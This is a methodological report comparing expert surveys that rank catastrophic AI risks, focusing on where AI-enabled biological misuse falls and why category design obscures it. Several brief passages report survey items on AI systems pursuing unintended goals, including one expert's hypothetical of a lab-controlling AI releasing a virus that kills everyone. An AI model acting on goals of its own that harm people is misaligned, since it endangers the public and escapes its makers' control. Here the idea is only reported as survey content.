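# How expert surveys rank catastrophic risks from AI, and where biological misuse falls in the rankings

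## What the surveys ask, and whom

Expert surveys of AI risk collect judgments about the harm AI might do. The respondents build AI systems, study their dangers or have a record of forecasting well. Researchers use surveys because the worst of these harms have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Since 2016 several groups have surveyed thousands of people, and the resulting rankings disagree. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in survey design. Respondents worked from different lists of risks and different definitions of a catastrophe, and some gave a probability while others gave a level of worry.

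Survey designers have treated biological weapons in very different ways. In this report, "biological misuse" is short for AI-enabled biological misuse, which means that a person who intends harm uses an AI system to help create, obtain or release a harmful biological agent. The term excludes natural pandemics, laboratory accidents (even if the laboratory uses AI in its research), and attacks made without help from AI. It also excludes cases where an AI system releases a pathogen on its own, pursuing a goal its makers never intended, because there is no human attacker.

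Survey questions rarely match these distinctions exactly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about a "human-caused epidemic", which excludes natural outbreaks but does not by itself distinguish an attack from an accident. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had one category for people using AI as a weapon and another for AI capabilities that could do harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own unintended goals. They concede that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Surveys also commonly group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

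### Ways of measuring a risk

Saeri and colleagues used a scale that illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. For each risk, respondents spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to 1 million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths.

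Suppose a respondent rates two hypothetical risks on this scale. Risk A causes damage all the time, as faulty medical software might. Risk B usually causes little damage but occasionally leads to disaster.

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 0% | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Risk B | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The tail probability is the probability a respondent gives to the worst level of harm in the question. Here it is 2% for A and 10% for B, so B ranks first. Mean severity is the average level of harm, with each level weighted by its probability. It is (0.60 × 3) + (0.38 × 4) + (0.02 × 5) = 3.42 for A and (0.50 × 1) + (0.40 × 2) + (0.10 × 5) = 1.80 for B, so A ranks first, even though the respondent's beliefs are the same.

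Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability times the harm it does. Calculating it requires actual quantities of harm, so suppose that a substantial outcome kills 50 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 2 million, and that the two lowest levels kill nobody. Risk A then has an expected toll of about 44,000 deaths and risk B one of 200,000, so B again ranks above A. This is because the step from severe to catastrophic is a single point on the scale but a two-hundredfold increase in deaths in this example. If B's catastrophe killed 200 million people, its expected toll would rise to 20 million, but its tail probability and mean severity would not change. This matters for biological risks, where the worst imaginable outcome lies far beyond the point at which most surveys' scales end. Expected harm is also the measure closest to standard practice. Saeri and colleagues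 note that the advice in the risk-management standard ISO 31000 is to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

To identify top concerns, researchers ask respondents to pick the one or few risks on a list that worry them most, then count the picks. Respondents give no probabilities, and the count doesn't show whether they picked a risk because it happens every day or because it would be much worse than the others. Ratings of concern have the same problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether respondents found a scenario likely or disastrous.

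Journalists ask prominent people even looser questions. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when its reporters privately ask AI leaders which AI risk worries them most, almost all name a killer pathogen. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely, so the leaders seem to be answering mostly about severity. Axios also doesn't specify how many people answered, and its reporters gave them no list of alternatives and no definition of how bad the event would have to be.

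### Who answers

The largest surveys are of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds so far, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six venues the year before. They kept the invitation vague about the survey's topic to avoid hearing only from people with strong views on AI risk, and offered respondents $50. About 15% of those with a working address responded. For the 2024 round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, reports 19,874 invitations and a 10% response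 rate. It adds that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size, and how much they bias the results depends on whether the people who didn't respond hold different views. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of invited researchers responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance that the groups the team could identify were fairly represented, but the team could not observe the opinions of people who didn't respond. A deeper limitation is that the respondents know machine learning but were not required to know any biology or to have practised forecasting.

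Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Respondents needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of respondents per rating ranges from 34 to 163.

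Selection may bias the results from these two groups in opposite directions. People who choose to study AI risk, and then volunteer for a survey about it, are likely to be more worried than their peers, as Saeri and colleagues admit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

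Biosecurity specialists work on preventing biological harm, whatever its source, and they are hard to recruit in large numbers. Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity or laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the organisation behind the study, says 59% had expertise in both fields; most had a doctorate. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered...*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that these 46 were about 3% of some 1,500 people invited. The invitation said the work would take 5 to 15 hours, which would deter most busy scientists whatever they thought of the risk, though it may have deterred the unworried ones more. The post reports finding only two other surveys of experts on engineered pandemics. In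 one, 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part. The other had 12 respondents with a background in synthetic biology, all of them graduate students.

Superforecasters are generalists who made accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. They have no special knowledge of AI or viruses, but they are practised at putting numbers on uncertain events and checking afterwards how wrong they were. A little direct evidence suggests that this helps with biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of a single randomised trial of uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. The trial used laboratory skills as a stand-in for the harmful task, and the superforecasters came closer to the result than the biosecurity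 and virology experts did. One trial doesn't settle who is better at judging a catastrophe decades away, which is a very different question.

### How the researchers collect the answers

In a one-off survey such as ESPAI, each respondent answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers. AI Impacts repeats ESPAI, but each round draws a new sample, so a change between rounds can reflect who replied as well as changes of mind. To keep the questionnaire short, the team also gives many questions to random subsets of respondents. In the 2023 round, 1,345 of the 2,778 respondents saw the question about the eleven scenarios.

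A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two, respondents received charts of the group's ratings and the reasons people had given, without names. Anonymity should keep an expert's reputation from swaying the group, and sharing reasons can resolve disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a definition. The process cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and some people may move their ratings towards the middle simply because they have seen the group's answers.

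A forecasting panel asks for probabilities of well-specified events, usually from the same people each time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. In its 2022 predecessor, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters made forecasts, debated them and then forecast again. The main advantage of this method is that researchers can eventually check the forecasts against what happened, though they will have to wait decades to check those for 2100.

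Panels also make heavy use of conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens first. Williams and colleagues asked for the risk of an epidemic in 2028 as things stood, and then under thirteen assumptions about what AI systems could do by then. The conditional answers are easy to misquote because they apply only if the assumption holds, and someone can give a high answer while doubting that it will.

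### Medians and means

Survey answers can be summarized by their median or their mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If nine people put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%, which is higher than nine of the ten answers. Answers about catastrophes often follow this pattern because most people give probabilities close to zero, so an outlying answer can be far above the rest but not far below them. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

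The median is the safer summary for describing a typical respondent, but it ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. If the tenth person in the example moved from 50% to 99%, the median would not change, even though that person may know something the others don't. Means also have a technical advantage when respondents spread points over several levels of harm, because the means still add up to 100%, while the medians may not. If three respondents are each certain of a different level, each level has a mean of one third but a median of 0%, so the medians add up to 0%.

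That is a decent reason for Saeri and colleagues to report means, but a mean is less stable when few people answer. With 34 respondents, one person who switches from 0% to 100% shifts it by about three percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. Comparing a mean from one survey with a median from another can therefore show a gap between two groups who believe much the same thing.

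### The main surveys side by side

Most comparisons in the literature draw on the six surveys below. The column to look at first is the catastrophe threshold, the amount of harm an event must do to count. Excluding extinction, the thresholds range from 50 deaths to about 800 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the ninth wave of LEAP, uses both a very low threshold and a very high one.

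| Survey | Date | Respondents | Catastrophe threshold | Time horizon | Own item for biological misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | 2022 | 80 experts, plus superforecasters | About 800 million deaths; a separate question on extinction | Up to 2100 | Yes for engineered pathogens, with or without AI |
| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | None for the concern ratings; extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment in separate questions | 30 years for concern; 100 years or no date for extinction | In part: engineered viruses are the example in an item on dangerous groups making powerful tools |
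| ESPAI 2024 (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | As in 2023 | 30 years for concern; no date in the general extinction question | In part, as in 2023 |
| Biorisk forecasts (Williams and colleagues) | Published July 2025 | 46 biosecurity and biology specialists, 22 superforecasters | More than 100,000 deaths | The single year 2028 | Yes: the whole survey concerns human-caused epidemics |
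| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | September to November 2025 | 272 AI risk specialists | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Five years, to 2030 | No: biology shares a category with cyberattacks and other weapons |
| LEAP, Wave 9 (Forecasting Research Institute) | May to June 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years; separately, a "major harm event" with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2030, 2050 and 2100; 2050 for the smaller event | None among the published highlights |

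## The Delphi study of 24 AI risks, where biological weapons share a category with cyberattacks

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about 24 AI risks, more than twice as many as the eleven scenarios in ESPAI. The core team works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, and published the results in June 2026. The list runs from unfair discrimination to the welfare of AI systems. The two broad categories that cover biological weapons both ranked at or near the top. Readers can only infer the panel's view of biological misuse itself from those two categories, which leaves a very wide range.

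### The panel and its questions

The 24 categories come from the AI Risk Repository, a database in which Slattery and colleagues sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Experts claimed knowledge of about eight categories on average. The most experts claimed to know about the lack of transparency in AI systems, and the fewest about environmental harm. Dangerous capabilities were claimed by 120 experts, and weapons and cyberattacks by 84.

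The rankings compare ratings from different, partly overlapping groups of people. A risk may rank high because it is worse than the others or because the people who study it are more pessimistic, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may be especially worried about their own subject. The "expertise" label is also so broad that a malware analyst and a specialist in biological weapons treaties could both claim it for weapons and cyberattacks. The published breakdown of the panel doesn't include the number of people who know biology. Of the experts who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies.

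Participation was reasonable for such a long survey. The team could track direct invitations and colleagues' nominations, and 163 of the 826 people contacted these ways (20%) completed the survey. Of the full panel of 272, 214 stayed for all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines these levels for ten areas of harm, only one of which is physical. A loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic financial harm. Catastrophic harm to infrastructure requires a collapse on the scale of a continent, and catastrophic harm to democratic norms requires a global collapse of democracy or a lasting authoritarian takeover. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the instructions told experts to use the highest level that any of them reached. This strongly affects what the results can show about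 biology, because a risk can count as catastrophic for its financial damage alone.

Everyone answered the severity question twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as now and add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short on purpose, because a more specific one (a percentage of GDP, for example) might have anchored people on a number that meant little to them. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies.

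Each of the resulting percentages is the average number of points, out of 100, that experts put on a level. A figure of 21% for "Catastrophic" could mean that every expert gave that level 21 points, or that a fifth of them gave it all 100 and the rest gave it almost none. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the project's interactive charts, describes one set of bars as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic", which is easy to misread as a share of the experts.

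### Three orders from one panel

The table shows the risks that reached the top five on mean severity or as a top concern, all under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Tail probability (95% interval) | Experts who picked it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | Outside the top five |
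| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Outside the top five |
| Disinformation and influence | Outside the top five | | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | Outside the top five | | 21.6% |

The risk labelled "competitive dynamics" is a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, as well as surveillance and censorship. "Loss of consensus reality" is the risk that personalised misinformation will leave people without a shared set of facts.

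The top five risks are nearly tied on mean severity. First and fifth place differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and all five means fall roughly halfway between "substantial" and "severe". If four of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks had moved all their points up one level, that category's mean would have risen by about 0.05 points.

These risks differ more in tail probability. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" have the highest, half a point apart, and "false information" is well below them. "Competitive dynamics" has the same mean severity as "weapons and cyberattacks", but its tail probability is 4.4 points lower. Its raters gave less weight to disaster but were more confident of fairly serious harm, putting more probability on the middle levels of the scale or less on the lowest ones.

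The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the experts' own answers and records how much the average moves. All the intervals in the table overlap, so the study reasonably supports placing both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" near the top, but not ranking one above the other. The intervals reflect only the error that comes from which experts happened to be in the group, so they would be just as narrow if the whole panel were wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and cite earlier research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. Their own experts disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level.

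Every expert on the panel saw all 24 risks and could pick up to three as top concerns, regardless of expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first. 26.8% of the experts chose that category, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three at random. Further down, the order differs a good deal from the order by severity. Overreliance on AI systems, for example, came eighth as a top concern and twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may be more salient, or that experts care about things the severity scale leaves out.

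The weapons and cyberattacks category therefore ranks first, or close to first, by all three measures, which is a more robust result than any one ranking alone. But this result applies to the category as a whole, which covers very different risks.

### The results under pragmatic mitigations

Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, when the experts assumed practical efforts to reduce them. The highest tail probabilities fell by nearly half. The probability for weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 percentage points and that for dangerous capabilities by 10, both to 12%. The probability for competitive dynamics also fell by 10 points, to 7%.

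Three more risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Environmental harm, which in this study means things like the energy use of data centres, came out level with the category that includes nuclear and biological weapons. This is partly because the severity scale counts large financial or ecological damage as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The small number of environmental raters (34) may also have contributed. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level, and say that small changes to the scale could push a risk across it. AI systems pursuing goals of their own ended just below 10%, at 9%.

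The highest risks fell furthest, possibly because the experts thought them easier to reduce or assumed that work on them had already begun. These risks may also have fallen furthest simply because they had more room to fall. The study's results cannot show which explanation is correct.

The drop is even harder to interpret for biological misuse, because an expert could have been thinking of any weapon in the category. One expert argued that cyber defence would improve until attackers and defenders were roughly balanced, with huge attacks still getting through but victims detecting them and rebuilding more often. That argument is sensible for cyberattacks, but it depends on replacing what was destroyed, which is impossible when a disease has killed people.

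### Where biological weapons are on the list

The full name of the weapons category is "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It covers using AI to develop cyber weapons, for instance by writing cheaper and more effective malware; using AI to develop new weapons or improve existing ones; and using weapons to cause mass harm. Biological weapons appear only as an example in the second part, alongside lethal autonomous weapons and chemical, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons.

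Summaries of the study can emphasize weapons over cyberattacks. One heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public overview, shortens the category to "weaponization", which leaves out cyberattacks. Elsewhere the overview calls it "weapons & cyberattacks (including CBRNE)", where the E stands for explosives. That label is accurate, but it draws attention to weapons of mass destruction in a category that also includes ordinary malware.

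Biological weapons also fall under dangerous capabilities, although the definition of that category doesn't use the word "biological". It lists eight things an AI system might be able to do, including deception, persuasion, cyber-offence, self-replication, and "weapons development and acquisition". Saeri and colleagues reserve the weapons category for harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, but an AI model that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen fits both categories.

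The paper is not quite consistent about whether its categories can overlap. A supplement on the study's design says that Slattery and colleagues built them to be mutually exclusive, which mattered because the experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. A footnote in the main text says that Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant category but did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive. The difference hardly matters for most of the 24 risks, but it leaves each expert to decide where biological weapons belong.

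Biology also appears in a third place, the category for AI systems that pursue their own goals. One expert commenting there imagined an AI system with control over laboratory experiments that, while trying to solve a human problem, creates a virus that escapes and kills everyone. Nobody in this scenario intends harm, so it is not biological misuse, but it shows how widely biological disasters can be spread across a list that has no separate category for them.

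### Why 21.0% is only an upper limit for biology

Call a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks *W*, and a catastrophic outcome from biological misuse *B*. By the category's definition, every case of *B* is also a case of *W*. So for any expert who follows the definition and gives consistent answers:

P(*B*) ≤ P(*W*)

This holds for each expert, so it also holds for their average. The average for *W* is 21.0%, so from the rating we know only that the average for *B* is between zero and 21.0%.

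Two invented experts show how little the number reveals. To keep the sums simple, suppose that each expects at most one catastrophe.

| | Through a cyberattack | Through a biological weapon | Through another weapon | Points for the whole category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 19% | 1% | 1% | 21% |
| Expert 2 | 3% | 15% | 3% | 21% |

The second expert thinks a biological catastrophe is fifteen times as likely as the first expert does. Both would have entered 21 points on the survey form, which had no place for the other numbers, so no later analysis of the ratings could tell the two experts apart.

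The actual biological share could be close to zero because a cyberattack can reach the catastrophic level without killing anybody. Suppose malware shuts down banks and shipping companies in several countries, causing $100 billion in losses but no injuries. The harm is negligible in the physical column but catastrophic in the financial one. Since the instructions were to use the highest level, the event counts as catastrophic, the same level as a pandemic with 50 million deaths.

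At least one expert reasoned this way, putting the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and arguing that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more damage than that. On this view, the catastrophe is already happening and does not involve biological weapons. A few such experts could account for much of the average. If ten of the 84 raters had put all 100 points on the catastrophic level because of cybercrime, and the other 74 had put an average of 10 points there, the result would have been 20.7%. This would fit the published average, but there is no evidence that the ratings actually looked like this.

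The first version of the scale set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, which testers said was too low. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, explaining that some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year and citing an estimate of the cost of cybercrime. The change left a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which begin at $100 billion, so an expert who expected losses of $50 billion had no level to choose. Experts also had to decide for themselves whether to add up smaller losses over the five years, as the one above did, or to look for a single enormous event. Another expert, writing about a different risk, asked whether harm meant all the damage involving AI or only the extra damage compared with a world without it. For cyberattacks, which were common before anyone used AI for them, the two readings could give very different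 numbers.

The financial threshold also makes it easier for a biological attack to qualify. An attack that killed 10,000 people would only be "severe" in the physical column, but if it closed borders and workplaces it could easily cost more than $100 billion. Whatever part of the 21.0% belongs to biological weapons may therefore include attacks far smaller than what people usually mean by an engineered pandemic. The probability of a biological attack that killed more than a million people would have to be lower than that part.

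The 21.0% is an upper limit on the experts' estimate for biological weapons only under two assumptions, and either could be wrong. The first is that the experts' answers are consistent. People sometimes give a specific event a higher probability than the broad category containing it, so the same 84 experts might have gone above 21.0% if they had rated biology alone. The second is that the experts counted biological weapons in this category. Anyone who counted them under dangerous capabilities instead would have left them out here, and the 21.0% would not limit that person's estimate for biology.

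Adding the figures for the two categories, 21.0% and 21.5%, gives 42.5%. This is roughly right as a ceiling on the chance of either outcome (the two groups of raters were not the same), but it would be far too high as an estimate because it counts a bioweapon that fits both definitions twice. Saeri and colleagues warn against a similar mistake with the whole list. They found that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but they caution that this does not imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask about that combined probability, and catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together.

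### What the experts wrote about weapons and cyberattacks

Experts could explain their ratings in writing, and Saeri and colleagues have published three to five excerpts for each risk, which give some idea of what the experts had in mind. The five excerpts for weapons and cyberattacks are almost entirely about computers.

In the first excerpt, the writer says that AI tools are making it easier to become a cybercriminal. The second, the only one that explains a severity rating, is the argument about cyber losses above $20 billion a year. Another describes a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. In another, the writer predicts that AI systems will be able to defeat any present-day digital defence within five years. Biology is mentioned only briefly, in an excerpt about who should be responsible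 for preventing harm, where the writer includes "bio and chem tooling" among the things that specialised AI systems might make possible.

Four of the five excerpts under dangerous capabilities mention biology or CBRN weapons. One expert calls AI models built for biology a "massive" CBRN risk if they advance, and another worries about help for novices. A third lists bioengineering among several low-probability, high-impact capabilities. The fourth expert's three top concerns are cyberweapons, the misuse of AI for chemical and biological threats, and the neglect of AI welfare. This expert lists cyberweapons and biological threats separately, although the study's definition puts cyberweapons and biological weapons in the same category. The excerpt appears under dangerous capabilities and AI welfare but not under weapons and cyberattacks.

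If many experts divided the risks this way, the 21.0% would be mostly a judgment about cyberattacks, and the panel's views on biology would be hidden in the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The five excerpts cannot establish that, because they don't show how often a topic came up. The team selected them from a larger pool of optional comments for being concrete, clear, different from each other, and representative of what several experts had said. Some don't belong to a single category, since the comment about cybercriminals also appears under AI security vulnerabilities and under fraud. A count of all the comments that mention biology in Saeri and colleagues' public data would be a much better test. It would still not produce a number for the risk, because people often write about whatever is easiest to illustrate, and there are always new examples of cyberattacks.

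The panel's ratings of who is vulnerable don't help show whether it considered biology under weapons and cyberattacks or under dangerous capabilities. The panel thought that companies providing computing power, cloud services and data had little to fear from most AI risks, but both of these categories were among the four exceptions. An exception for weapons and cyberattacks alone would have suggested that the panel was thinking of malware in that category rather than pathogens, which threaten a cloud company's staff no more than anyone else.

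The method may have strengthened any leaning towards cyberattacks. If most of the comments shared on this category were about hacking, experts who first thought of pathogens would have read mostly about hacking in the later rounds, which could have narrowed their understanding of the category.

### Why the study kept the category whole

Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that their groupings may have masked important distinctions within each category. Their example is the category containing biological weapons, which covers both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and lone individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. They suggest that later studies examine variation within the highest-priority risks.

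The team did not split all 24 categories into their parts at the outset because that would have made the survey unmanageable for the experts. For each category, an expert already had to fill in five severity levels under two scenarios, the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors. That makes 38 numbers per category, or about 320 for an expert with the average number of categories, and the team asked experts to return twice to review their answers.

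The argument is weaker if the study had split only one category. A separate line for biological weapons that asked only about severity would have added ten numbers to a form that at most 84 people had to fill out.

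## Surveys that list biological misuse as a separate item

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI comes closer than the Delphi study to listing biological weapons separately, because one of its scenarios uses engineered viruses as the example. Nearly three quarters of the AI researchers who rated that scenario thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, though more said the same about deepfakes. Older surveys included engineered pandemics, or misuse in general, in quite different lists of risks. Together, the surveys show that naming a risk makes answers easier to interpret, but not that it raises the risk's ranking.

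### How AI researchers rated the scenario in 2023

Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. The 2022 round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers who publish in these venues are better placed to judge what AI systems may soon be able to do than whether a terrorist could use them to produce a working pathogen.

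The 1,345 people who rated the eleven scenarios were a random subset of respondents, so they should resemble the full sample. Few respondents quit partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written to defend the survey's methods, reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the last page, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The scenarios also came before any mention of human extinction, so the extinction questions could not have made the ratings more pessimistic.

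AI Impacts thinks that people who already worry about AI were probably keener to take part in ESPAI, but that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Even if all of them expressed serious concern about the engineered-virus scenario, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 73% to about 70%, or (73 − 10.3) / 89.7.

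Demographic differences in participation also have a fairly small effect on the results. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also took part less often and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower participation would have made the sample slightly less worried than the people invited. In any case, a sample that is too worried overall would mostly raise all eleven ratings together, and the ranking would be distorted only if the people who did not take part worried about different things.

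The table lists the scenarios that ranked highest in 2023, with their figures from the next round, which Portfolio reports. Each figure is the share of respondents who thought the scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years.

| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
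| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69% to 72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69% to 72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69% to 72% |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | Outside the top five | 46% |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | Outside the top five | 43% |

Engineered viruses came joint third out of eleven scenarios in 2023. With 1,345 respondents, a figure of 73% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That is small enough to conclude that the scenario ranked below manipulation of public opinion, but too large to conclude that it ranked above inequality, which was two points lower.

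### What the 73% measures

Grace and colleagues word the item as "AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)". Engineered viruses are only an example, so someone who mainly fears that criminals will use AI to write malware, or that militias will build better drones, could give the item the highest rating without thinking about biology. There is also a small chance that some computer scientists took "engineered viruses" to mean computer viruses. The team had test respondents think aloud while answering draft questions, which would probably have caught a common misreading, though perhaps not a rare one.

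The item is also narrower than biological misuse in some respects. It mentions groups, so respondents must decide whether a lone attacker or a government counts. It also covers making the tool but not using it, so it is unclear how concerned a researcher should say they are if they think a group could make a virus but would be caught before releasing it.

Despite these problems, the 73% in ESPAI is decent evidence that AI researchers as a group take biological misuse seriously, though it doesn't tell us how many would have said so about biology alone. A Delphi expert could rate weapons and cyberattacks highly with only cybercrime in mind, but anyone who rated the ESPAI item had just read the words "engineered viruses". A large majority would be unlikely to express serious concern about a scenario if they thought its only example was harmless.

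A concern rating isn't evidence of how likely respondents think an attack is, because it doesn't separate probability from severity. Suppose a researcher expects AI-generated fakes in every election but thinks each does modest damage. She also gives a 1% chance to an engineered pandemic that kills a hundred million people. She could reasonably rate both "extreme". Her estimates imply an expected toll of a million deaths from the pandemic, but readers couldn't learn that from her two identical ratings.

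Combining "substantial" and "extreme" concern into one percentage hides how many respondents chose each. If all 86% of the people worried about false information had chosen "substantial", and all 73% of those worried about dangerous groups had chosen "extreme", false information would still come first in the table. The actual split was surely less lopsided, but the choice of cut-off matters most for a risk that gets attention mainly because its worst case is so bad. Grace and colleagues sort the scenarios in their chart by extreme concern alone, so a reader who takes the order from the chart and the percentages from the text is combining two different rankings.

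The question's format also limits what a high figure can mean. Respondents rated each scenario separately, so they could express concern about both deepfakes and engineered viruses without choosing between them, and the shares for the top five scenarios add up to 382%. The Delphi experts, by contrast, could each pick only three top concerns.

People tend to express a lot of concern when they don't have to choose between risks. AI Impacts reports that, for each of the eleven scenarios, at least a third of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same was true of an option labelled "other". The people who rated "other" may have had a particular danger in mind, but if an unnamed risk can reach a third, almost any plausible danger added to the list probably could too. The engineered-virus item reached 73%, so a tendency to express concern about any listed risk can't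 explain its rating.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 round in September 2026. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that the team then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 in the analysis.

The item on dangerous groups hardly moved. It still ranked below false information and the manipulation of public opinion, and close to authoritarian control and inequality. Portfolio gives one range, 69% to 72%, for that cluster of three, so the item ranked third, fourth or fifth.

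Its share fell by between one and four points. If about half of the respondents rated the scenarios, as in 2023, chance could easily explain most of that drop. The shares for the two leading scenarios fell by similar amounts (three and two points), which suggests that the 2024 respondents were slightly less worried in general, or used the scale slightly differently, rather than being less worried about viruses in particular.

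The gap below the leading group is much larger. Only 46% had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI system with badly set goals, and 43% about an AI system that causes a catastrophe. AI researchers were far more likely to express serious concern about people using AI to make dangerous tools than about AI systems causing harm on their own. This may be because misuse requires fewer assumptions. Dangerous groups already exist, while many researchers in 2024 still considered a machine with harmful goals of its own fairly speculative.

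The answers date from December 2024, so they are limited evidence of what researchers think today. They were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and AI systems improved a great deal in that time. A researcher who thought in 2024 that AI systems were of little use to a would-be bioterrorist may well think differently now, and views on the other scenarios may well have changed too.

### Engineered pandemics and superintelligent AI on one list, in 2008

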